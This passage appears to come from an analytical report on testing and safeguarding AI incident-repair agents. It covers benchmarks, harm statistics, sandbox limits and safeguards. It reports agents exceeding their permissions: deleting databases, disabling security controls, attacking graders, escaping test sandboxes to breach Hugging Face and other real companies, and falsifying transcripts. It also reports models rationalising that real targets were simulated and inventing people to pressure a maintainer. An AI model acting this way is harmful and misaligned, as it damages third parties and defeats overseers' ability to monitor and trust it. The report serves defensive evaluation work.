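| Durability | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The 91.5% repair rate and the cleanup rate of less than half come from different tasks, so they can't be combined to conclude that fewer than half of the successful repairs were clean. All the cleanup checks come from two tasks. In one, the agent had to close an incident after restoring a data-sharing service. A marker for the open incident almost always remained, so only 1 of 54 checks passed. This is better evidence of unfinished work than of new harm, though a stale marker could mislead the next engineer.

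In the same task, a rebuilt server no longer matched its registered identity, so clients could not use it. Some agents corrected the identity but made another server unreachable, which is a clear side effect. Checking only the identity would have passed these agents, but the verifier also tried to retrieve data through the whole system, and the retrieval failed.

In another task, diagnosis itself destroyed evidence. A database keeps recent changes in a write-ahead log before merging them into its main file. With 13 of the 18 combinations, the agent at least once opened the damaged database before copying this log. Opening the database can make it merge or discard the log, which the agent needed to recover the missing data. The verifier can detect the loss, but a permission system might treat opening a database as a harmless read.

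Gao and colleagues also had a language model check the recorded commands for dangerous actions. The audit flagged 27 of 16,511, most of them attempts to inspect the test's grading system. Three were destructive file operations, including one that deleted live database copies and another that wiped a server to make it rejoin its cluster. Two others disabled a security control across seven machines because one of its rules was blocking the work.

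An audit of commands can catch risks that are not visible in the final state. If an agent deletes one copy of the data and the cluster rebuilds it from the others, a verifier may find nothing missing, but the same command would have caused permanent loss if the other copies had been damaged. But the audit is less reliable than the state checks. Logs were missing for some runs, and Gao and colleagues warn that an unflagged run was not necessarily safe.

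### Comparing an agent with no agent

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much users suffered compared with a run in which no agent acted. Each test lasted about 90 minutes, with roughly 60 faults, many of them overlapping. The agent started every two minutes and had to work out from alerts what had gone wrong. The test program removed any fault the agent did not repair within 4 to 12 minutes.

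The measure of service degradation is

D = ∫ min{1, e(t) + ℓ(t)} q(t) dt

Here e(t) is the share of requests that fail at time t, ℓ(t) is the share that take more than 2.5 seconds, and q(t) is the number of requests per second. Suppose the shop receives 100 requests a second for ten minutes, and 20% fail and another 10% are slow. D is then 0.3 × 100 × 600 = 18,000 degraded requests. If the same faults degrade 24,000 requests without an agent, the agent's degradation level is 18,000 / 24,000 = 75%. A level above 100% means users would have been better off without the agent.

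Tian and colleagues reported levels from 77.4% to 150.5%, averaged over three applications. The worst, 150.5%, came from a simple agent that used the model Kimi K2.5, retrieved telemetry and made one plan each time it started. The same design scored 93.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The best, 77.4%, came from a method that repaired none of the faults by the benchmark's definition. Its actions may have helped in ways that did not count as repairs, or the runs may have differed by chance. Another method has no score for out-of-scope actions, which suggests that it made no changes, yet its levels were 92.8% and 98.6%. Differences of several points may therefore be noise.

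Tian and colleagues also calculate the share of an agent's actions that were forbidden or reached outside the services the fault could affect. No agent attempted a forbidden operation. The agent with the highest rate of out-of-scope actions, 34.9%, had a degradation level of 100.8%, almost the same as with no agent. The simple agent with the worst degradation went out of scope in only 1.5% of its actions, so an agent can make users worse off even with actions that are within scope.

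The degradation measure gives the net effect on users, which can hide side effects. If the shop's agent restores checkout quickly but breaks billing, the level could still be well below 100%. The measure covers only requests that reach the application's entry point, so billing's failure might not affect it at all. The shop would have to calculate D separately for billing.

### Clean runs and rare harms

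Suppose an agent completes 300 runs and a perfect verifier finds no harm. If the runs are independent, the formula from the sabotage calculation also gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate p after n clean runs:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 runs without harm, a harm rate of 1% is still plausible. The table shows what that rate would mean for a company whose agent handles 50 incidents a day.

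| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 2.4 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | One every 2 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 20 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every 200 days |

The first row has as many runs as one model at one reasoning setting in Incident-Arena. These are upper bounds, so the true rate may be much lower, or zero. If one of the 300 runs causes harm, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, or 1.6%.

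Repeated runs of the same task provide less information than the formula assumes. If 300 runs consist of 20 tasks with 15 attempts each, an agent that behaves safely on a task once will probably do so again. A standard correction replaces n with an effective number of runs:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of attempts per task, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 38 independent ones, and the upper bound is roughly 8%. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 20, and the bound is about 14%. Testers limited to 300 runs should therefore use more incidents and repeat each one fewer times.

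The verifier also misses some harm. If it detects a share s of harmful runs, the bound after n clean runs becomes approximately 3 / (sn). For 300 clean runs, a verifier that catches half of the harmful runs doubles the bound from 1% to 2%. A verifier that checks only checkout detects no billing failures (s = 0), so no number of clean runs can bound their rate.

Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by measuring the danger in two parts. They estimate how often a hazard is present in real incidents, then deliberately include it in the test to find out how often the agent causes harm:

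P(harm from the hazard) = P(hazard) × P(harm | hazard)

Suppose that 2% of the company's incidents require the agent to run a test suite that writes to the production database, and that the agent causes harm in 25% of sandbox runs with this hazard. The hazard would then lead to harm in 0.5% of all incidents, or one harmful session every four days at 50 incidents a day. A hundred sandbox runs with the hazard would give a useful estimate of the 25%, but a hundred ordinary incidents would include only about two with the hazard. The 2% has to come from the company's own records, and the method covers only hazards that the testers think to include.

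## When the sandbox misleads or leaks

Anyone who relies on estimates from sandbox runs assumes that the agent would behave the same way in production and that the runs harm nobody. The agent's behavior always differs somewhat between the two settings. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a government institute discovered that sandbox runs had also caused harm.

### What a copy leaves out

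Even a careful copy of the shop is smaller than the original and lacks its history, its other teams and many of its outside connections. Each of these differences can cause a test to miss harm or exaggerate it.

| Missing from the sandbox | Harm this can hide | Harm this can exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Retries overload the database only when thousands of customers are waiting | Restarting one pod stops a service that has 12 pods in production |
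| History | A freshly built configuration file does not contain the forgotten administrator token | The agent has no notes from last year's similar incident, so it guesses |
| Neighbouring teams | Nobody else is changing the database while the agent works | No colleague is watching who might stop a bad repair |
| Hidden dependencies | The accountants' monthly export reads a table that the agent deletes | A stand-in for the payment company rejects requests that the real one would accept |

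On balance, these gaps probably make agents look safer than they are. Testers can reproduce only the hazards they know about, and accidents often involve hazards that nobody had noticed, such as the powerful token in the PocketOS case. The main exception is that sandboxes lack the colleagues who catch some mistakes in production.

The most obvious difference between a sandbox and production is scale. Fu and colleagues run each Incident-Arena application, with its monitoring and simulated users, on one rented machine with 8 virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. This setup can show whether a repair works, but it could not reproduce a whole region's servers having to renew their leases at once, which is partly why the AWS outage of October 2025 lasted so long.

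Results may not even carry over from one sandbox to another. On the six Incident-Arena tasks that use a business-management application, Muse Spark 1.3 passed 37.0% of its runs and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 30.0%. On the 13 tasks that use the chat application, Muse Spark passed 19.2% and Fable passed 51.8%. The two groups also contain different kinds of fault, so the application may not explain the reversal. A company that runs neither application still has no good way to tell which ranking would apply to its own systems.

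Wang and colleagues address this problem by setting three requirements for a replication. It must have a matched control, an ordinary way of doing the task must lead to the hazard, and every element must come from the incident report or its sources. Without the last two, an experiment could isolate the hazard's effect but test a situation that never occurred.

Reports leave out many details, such as the agent's standing instructions, and the researchers fill these gaps with neutral defaults. In a blind rebuild of some replications, the tested models did harm in 11 of 30 sessions, compared with 11 of 33 in the original builds, so the builder's choices may not matter much. But both builds relied on the same reports, so any detail a report omits would be missing from both.

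### Repairs made for the grader

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. If the verifier measures only how fast the checkout page loads, the shop's agent could serve a saved copy of the page, which would load quickly while every order failed.

After their 3,000 runs had finished, Fu and colleagues looked for this behaviour by having a language model read the record of each run and give it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more counted as an attempt, a broad category that included searching for solution files. Attempts usually did not affect the result. A score of 0.85 or more counted as an exploit, meaning the agent had a strategy for passing the checks instead of making the intended repair.

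The main analysis used GPT-6 Astra as the judge. The researchers then compared it with three other models on the 2,272 runs that all four had scored.

| Judge | Runs flagged at either level | Runs flagged as exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

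κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs that both judges put in the same category, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each category. Opus 5 and Astra agreed on 44.4% of runs. Opus 5 rated 85.0% of runs honest and 15.0% suspicious, while Astra rated 31.7% honest and 65.1% suspicious, so the expected agreement is 0.850 × 0.317 + 0.150 × 0.651 ≈ 0.367. Kappa is about 0.12, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Opus 5.5 and Gemini had the highest kappa, at 0.67.

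The judges disagree mostly about how suspicious a run must be before they flag it. Opus 5.5 and Astra have a kappa of only 0.20, but they rank the runs by suspicion in a similar order (a correlation of 0.85). The scores are therefore useful for choosing which runs a person should read, but they do not establish how many agents tried to cheat. The comparison leaves out 728 runs, nearly all because at least one judge refused to score them. If models tend to refuse records that look like hacking, the most suspicious runs may be missing.

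In the clearest case, from an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading pod and ran its own code there. Fu and colleagues blame how they built the environment, because they had left out information the agent needed to submit its work.

If an agent successfully exploits the grader, the test records a broken shop as repaired, and measured harm is too low. An attack on the grader can also make measured harm too high, because production has no grader to attack. But production has alerts, and an agent that attacks a grader to pass a test might also raise an alert's threshold so that the alert clears. Testers should be slow to dismiss such attacks as artefacts of the test.

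### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can tell tests from ordinary use, and Fu and colleagues cite the study's result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AUC of 0.83. Given one record from a test and one from ordinary use, the model would rate the test record as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

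That figure shows that a model from 2025 could often make the distinction. It does not show how often a model thinks about the question during a repair, or whether it then acts differently. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share r of its runs and does no harm in those, while in the rest it does harm at its production rate h. Then

measured harm rate = (1 − r) × h

If h is 5% and r is 60%, the test will show a harm rate of 2%. More runs would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5%.

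Fu and colleagues try to remove clues that the agent is being tested. They write instructions with no formatting marks, avoid phrases typical of AI-written text, and include little more than the agent needs. But the instructions still include a time limit and directions for submitting the work, and few real outages come with either. A tester could measure the effect of such clues by running the same incident with and without them.

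The evidence from 2026 consists of individual cases, in which models that recognised a test did not always behave better. In AISI's September simulation, Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that its surroundings might not be real. If a model takes more risks because it thinks nothing is at stake, the sandbox overstates the harm it would do in production, but only if the model can tell when it is in production.

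### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks in which an agent must attack software and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no known solution. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

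OpenAI gave the agents access to an internal package service so they could install software. It assumed that each agent was offline and separate from the others, but the service had its own internet connection. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, many test environments also shared one credential for the service. The agents used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for each other.

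Between 10 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts and an application that belonged to customers of other companies. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its security tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

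Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI's investigators to files the agents had stored outside the company. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them matched credentials it had already replaced. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

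Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI began ending ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July and blocked the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down a version it had missed from the same family.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

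Most of the agents on the board had already worked out a flag by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they got it. Grader exploitation caused this leak, since the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check, so the intrusion could not have improved any agent's score.

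Agents also learned to falsify their transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found some falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of it on a small scale. Agents can therefore cheat more easily on a test that relies on transcripts than on one that inspects the system's final state. The statistical formulas for clean runs are also less reliable here, because they assume independent runs and these agents were exchanging methods on the message board.

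The investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents, its response or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Real companies in a fictional exercise

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The later Anthropic assessment cited above reports four such intrusions.

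In each case, Claude had to find a flag on a machine belonging to a fictional company. The instructions described a simulation without internet access and set no limit on where to look. But the machines were online because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, so it attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. In a third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

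The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs but carried on, twice reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. The research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. This caution is justified because each model faced a different scenario.

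Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026. The date was poor evidence, since every production system it worked on that year would have shown the same year. A repair agent that reasoned like this could treat the shop's live database as part of a simulation.

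Anthropic found these cases only by searching 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, about 1 in 23,500, had led to an intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed anything. An ordinary test programme of a few thousand runs would probably miss a problem this rare, but a large laboratory runs enough tests for it to happen repeatedly.

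Other companies had similar trouble in tests run by Irregular. The Record reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said their models had reached the public internet during the tests, and that all three blamed a misconfigured environment for the attacks on outside networks that followed. Irregular did not disclose the total number of incidents. A mistake at one testing company can affect all the developers that use it.

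### AISI's open connection

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to find a way out of the sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, which compared a new simulated network with an existing one. The agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

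AISI had assumed that agents would use the connection to download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents also acted against real people and organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), based on the published counts. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several attempts failed only because a person was careful.

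The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended every run within an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says a second testing organisation reported further cases the day AISI published its findings.

AISI says the agents overstepped partly because the task was too hard. Some prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But other agents overstepped despite correct instructions. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, does not settle how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

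### A threat model for the test

These cases all come from security tests, where the agents were told to break into something. An agent told to repair a shop has less reason to attack anyone, so the same rates would probably not apply. But the risk extends beyond security work. The first attempt OpenAI recorded to get out through the package service, on 8 May, came from an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open the online files it needed. Claude Opus 5 attacked Incident-Arena's grader during a repair task.

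A test environment therefore needs its own threat model. The assets to protect are third-party systems, the tester's infrastructure and the test results. Testers have to treat the agent as untrusted, because the test is meant to find out what it does.

| Part of the environment | What went wrong in 2026 | An equivalent in the shop's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Many of OpenAI's test environments shared one credential for the package service | The copied configuration file still contains billing's real payment key |
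| Network routes | Anthropic believed that its partner's machines were offline | The copy can still connect to the production database |
| Shared services | OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through the package service | Two test runs write to the same log store, so one agent can read what another left |
| Stopping the run | OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after the alert of 27 June | The test runs overnight, and nobody on duty may end it |

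The shop's engineers can work out the test agent's reachable set with the same method as in production. They have to include the services the sandbox depends on and those services' permissions, because OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through such a service.

Before the first run, someone should try to connect from inside the sandbox to production, to the payment company and to an ordinary website. A written description of the network is not enough, since Anthropic and Irregular both had a wrong one. Incident-Arena sends all outside traffic through a filter that allows only the models' own services and sites that distribute software packages. That is much stricter than an open connection, but the exception for packages needs close attention after what happened at OpenAI.

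Several of the worst cases began with a task that the agent could not complete as intended. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on OpenAI's message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Testers already need a script that performs a known correct repair to check the verifier. Running it beforehand would show that a task has a solution, and would have made the test safer as well as fairer. The agent should also have an acceptable way to report that it cannot finish.

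The engineers have to decide in advance which alerts end a run, who may end it outside office hours, and how to revoke the agent's credentials when it ends. The agent must not be able to reach the switch that ends the run. AISI's staff needed an hour to stop the run once they understood what was happening, but the agents had already been active for days because the monitoring was not designed to follow the test in real time.

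Tighter isolation limits what a test can reveal. Irregular maintains that a full test of security skills requires internet access (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). Repair tests face a milder version of the same conflict. If the shop connects its sandbox to the real payment company, the test may reveal an undocumented dependency, but a mistaken retry could charge real customers. With a simulated payment company, nobody can lose money, but the dependency stays hidden. For an agent whose behaviour is still unknown, the simulated company is the better choice, provided that the engineers do not count payments as tested.

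## Safeguards and the threats they answer

Sandbox tests never include every hazard, so operators also need safeguards against errors an agent makes in production. Hazard warnings and telemetry sanitisation improve the evidence an agent works from. Other safeguards limit the actions it can take or make their effects easier to reverse.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A narrow credential limits what the agent can reach, and a short-lived one leaves little time for anyone to reuse it. In Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes, each agent has its own identity and tokens that expire quickly. It can change only part of the cluster and connect only to listed destinations.

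Expiry matters less than scope while an agent is at work. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and few tokens expire that fast.

Kubernetes' ordinary permissions are too coarse for some limits, so Podala Narasimha adds an admission policy, a rule that the cluster applies to the content of each request. His example policy forbids agents from deleting programs, scaling them to zero or changing the cluster's control software. Under this policy, the shop's agent could still cut the order service from 12 pods to one. The policy also covers only requests made under an agent's identity, so it would not stop an agent that found and used an engineer's token.

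Operators can also separate read access from write access. *AOI* (2026) assigns diagnosis to a read-only component and repair to another whose changes must pass a check. A planted log entry then reaches a component that can't change anything, although that component may still pass a false diagnosis to the one that makes repairs.

An agent with too narrow a role has to stop and wait for a person, as Takayama's did when it could not restore a database access rule.

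### A fixed menu of actions

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a Kubernetes repair system that can take only four actions, each with a limit. It can add one pod, add a tenth of a processor, evict one pod so that Kubernetes replaces it, or return a program to its earlier version. A planner, which can be a language model or a set of fixed rules, proposes one action. Ordinary code then checks the proposal against the limits and the cluster's current state, and only that code has permission to make the change.

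The researchers released a faulty version of a service in ten live runs. ARBITER rolled it back every time, in about 80 seconds. Kubernetes' standard autoscaler, which adds pods when processors are busy, added copies of the faulty version in five runs. In the other five, the fault caused delay without using the processor, and the autoscaler did nothing.

Those ten runs used the fixed rules as the planner. When Habibi and Leon-Garcia later gave the recorded evidence to three Claude models, each chose the same rollback in all ten cases. In a different live test, Claude Sonnet identified the right service in all five runs. The checks also rejected all 11 deliberately invalid proposals, including a request for 99 pods. These are the designers' own results. Their test program approved every plan that passed the checks, so the experiments provide little evidence about human approval.

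ARBITER automatically reverses only two of its four actions, adding a pod and adding processor capacity. It reverses them if pods stop being ready, but a failed invoice run would not trigger a reversal. Limiting each action also doesn't limit their combined effect. Three permitted additions would take the shop from 12 order pods to 15, enough to leave billing short of database connections.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to security incidents. SIEM and XDR systems collect security events and respond to them. Three of the paper's four authors work for Clone Systems, the company whose staff built the system the paper describes.

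The model chooses from six actions, such as blocking a network address, stopping a process or disabling a user, and names the target. Software checks the target's format and inserts it into a prepared command. A planted log entry therefore cannot make the model write an arbitrary command, but it can influence which action and target the model chooses.

In a test with 54 simulated alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. Of these, 36 correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. One proposed stopping a process but named the wrong target, in a format the checker would have rejected. The other four proposed blocking an address in a scenario that called for disabling a compromised account.

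Koutidis and colleagues count those four as contained because the menu includes blocking an address. But the menu would have allowed the wrong response, and also a correctly formatted request to block the shop's payment company. Nothing ran in the test because every action was waiting for manual approval.

### Dry runs

A dry run reports what a command would do without making the change. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instructs its repair agent to use one whenever the command allows it. Dry runs catch invalid commands, and a good one also lists the resources the command would affect. Such a list could have prevented the DataTalks.Club deletion.

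A dry run usually covers only the direct change. For the shop's connection pools, it would show that 20 becomes 25, but not that billing will run short of connections that night. The result can also go out of date before the real command runs, as the Enactor's check did in the AWS outage. It is safest for software to apply exactly the change the dry run listed, and to refuse if the system has changed since. This also prevents a saboteur from previewing one command and running another.

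### Human approval

An approver can stop any harmful action they recognise. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

In August, Anthropic published a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a purpose-built environment. Willison explains that partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the commands.

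The Japanese technology site ITmedia gives the underlying counts in *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*. Testers refused 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, testers had refused only 6, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

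Anthropic makes the product, and it announced these results when it made auto mode the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not responsible for a live system. An engineer responsible for the shop's database might be more careful, or less careful at 3 AM. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that routine approvals are weak, but it doesn't measure how often an on-call engineer would catch a bad repair.

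According to ITmedia, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented but only 3% of its requests for permission. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but they may also think harder about one plan than about 50 commands. To improve approval, the shop's agent could submit its whole repair at once, with the owner of each database session it wants to end and the steps for reversing the change. Software should fill in the owners, because a saboteur could mislabel them.

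### Automated review of actions

Automated review avoids the problem of human fatigue. On 25 March 2026, Anthropic described one such reviewer, the classifier behind auto mode. A fast filter flags actions that might be dangerous, and a slower stage then reasons about them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because they may contain planted text.

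The table gives Anthropic's own test results. A false alarm means that the classifier blocked a harmless action.

| Stage | False alarms in 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the classifier much less disruptive but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

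In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the shop, it could take "fix checkout" as permission to end every old database session. It also could not determine from the tool results that one of those sessions belonged to billing.

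False alarms matter more during an outage than in ordinary coding. If false alarms were independent, a repair with 50 reviewed actions would have an 18% chance of triggering at least one. The rate may be higher in incident response because many legitimate repairs look destructive. A blocked agent usually tries another way, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person. If no user is present, it shuts down, which could leave a repair half finished.

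Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, actions that users had not explicitly requested caused harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements, in tests by the AI safety company Apollo Research. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so 7% does not measure how often the classifier misses attacks in ordinary use. Rehberger later got planted content past the same kind of review.

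The August experiment measured how people usually review commands rather than how well they could review them, so it does not contradict Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the agent changes one pod and checks the result before changing the others. A setting that crashes the order service would affect one of 12 pods instead of closing the shop.

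The method works poorly when the harm depends on the total. If k of the shop's 12 pods have pools of 25 connections and the rest still have 20, the order service and billing together can need

240 + 5k + 40 = 280 + 5k

connections. The database allows 320, so the first eight pods cause no shortage even when both services are at their busiest, and the ninth does. If billing is idle during the rollout, all 12 stages may look healthy. Similarly, a version with a known security flaw can pass every stage because it works normally until someone attacks it.

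Some actions have no stages. An agent can't delete a shared database from one pod at a time.

### Undo in STRATUS

STRATUS, the repair agent that can undo a failed attempt before trying again, treats each attempt as a transaction, a group of commands that either all take effect or all get reversed. It decides between the two by comparing the severity of the system's problems before and after:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

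Here, s is the state of the system, |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service promises, such as a maximum response time, and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem matters. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

STRATUS records the starting state and runs up to 20 commands. It keeps the result if

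μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

and undoes everything if severity has risen. Chen and colleagues call this rule Transactional No-Regression. In one of their examples, a repair starts at severity 15, rises to 22 while a program is offline and ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps it. Another starts at 15 and ends at 30, so STRATUS returns the system to 15.

STRATUS stores each change on a stack with the state that preceded it, and undoes changes by restoring those states in reverse order. It refuses actions it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Only one of its agents may make changes at a time.

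Chen and colleagues prove that no sequence of repairs can leave severity above its starting level, because a kept repair leaves it equal or lower and an undone repair restores the earlier state. The proof assumes that undo works perfectly, and it does not cover the states during a repair. In the second example, customers experience severity 30 until the undo finishes.

The researchers tested undo with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab.

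| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after undoing the failed attempt | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undoing it | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

STRATUS's own developers ran this small test with a model that is now old, but the difference between nine and three is large. Failed repairs seem to make the next attempt harder, so undoing them can help an agent finish its work as well as limit the damage.

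The rule protects only what the severity measure includes. If the shop's agent clears the checkout alert but causes an equally weighted billing alert, severity is unchanged, so STRATUS would keep the repair. It would also keep the enlarged connection pools, because severity falls in the afternoon and billing fails only at night. Raising an alert's threshold would lower severity without fixing anything, so neither an overeager agent nor a saboteur should be able to edit the alerts that the rule depends on.

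### What cannot be undone

Undo does not work on disclosed data or sent messages. The shop can replace a leaked password and correct a false order confirmation, but it cannot take back what people have already read. It can refund a payment, though the customer may have been short of money in the meantime.

An agent may be unable to tell whether it needs to undo a payment. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 fault scenarios, describes a case in which a payment company completes a charge but its reply never arrives, so the agent receives only a timeout. If the agent treats the timeout as a failed payment and retries, it may charge the customer twice. It should first check with the payment company whether the charge went through, or attach a unique reference to the payment so that the company ignores the duplicate.

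Undoing a change can also destroy data that users have written since. Suppose the agent changes the format of the shop's order table at 14:20 and decides to undo this at 14:50, after customers have placed 400 orders. Restoring the 14:20 copy would erase those orders. Keeping them requires a program that converts them to the old format, and that program is a new change that could go wrong.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that application data and outside interactions may need compensating actions. The longer a harmful change goes unnoticed, the more records the shop has to convert.

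### Recovery by the agent itself

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tests whether an agent can clean up after causing harm. Each AIR rule names a tool, describes a harmful result to look for after the agent uses it, and gives instructions for containing the harm and recovering. The agent then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 in coding, simulated household work and web browsing. They report success rates above 90% for detection, recovery and prevention. But in 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, they marked recovery as not applicable because the harm was irreversible. Only 122 of the 567 coding incidents, about a fifth, were in categories where recovery was possible, and AIR recovered from all of them. It detected all eight deletions of sensitive files but could not restore the files.

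AIR's designers ran these tests and wrote the rules from the tests' own list of risks. When GPT-5 wrote the rules for coding, detection fell to 84.6%. Some of its rules required the agent to restore a deleted file, which was impossible. The checks made harmless tasks 40% to 44% slower in the household and browsing tests, although they caused no false alarms in 85 such tasks.

None of the tests involved a production outage. AIR also relies on the agent that caused the harm to notice and repair it, which is reasonable after a mistake but offers no protection against an agent that causes harm deliberately.

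### Backups beyond the agent's reach

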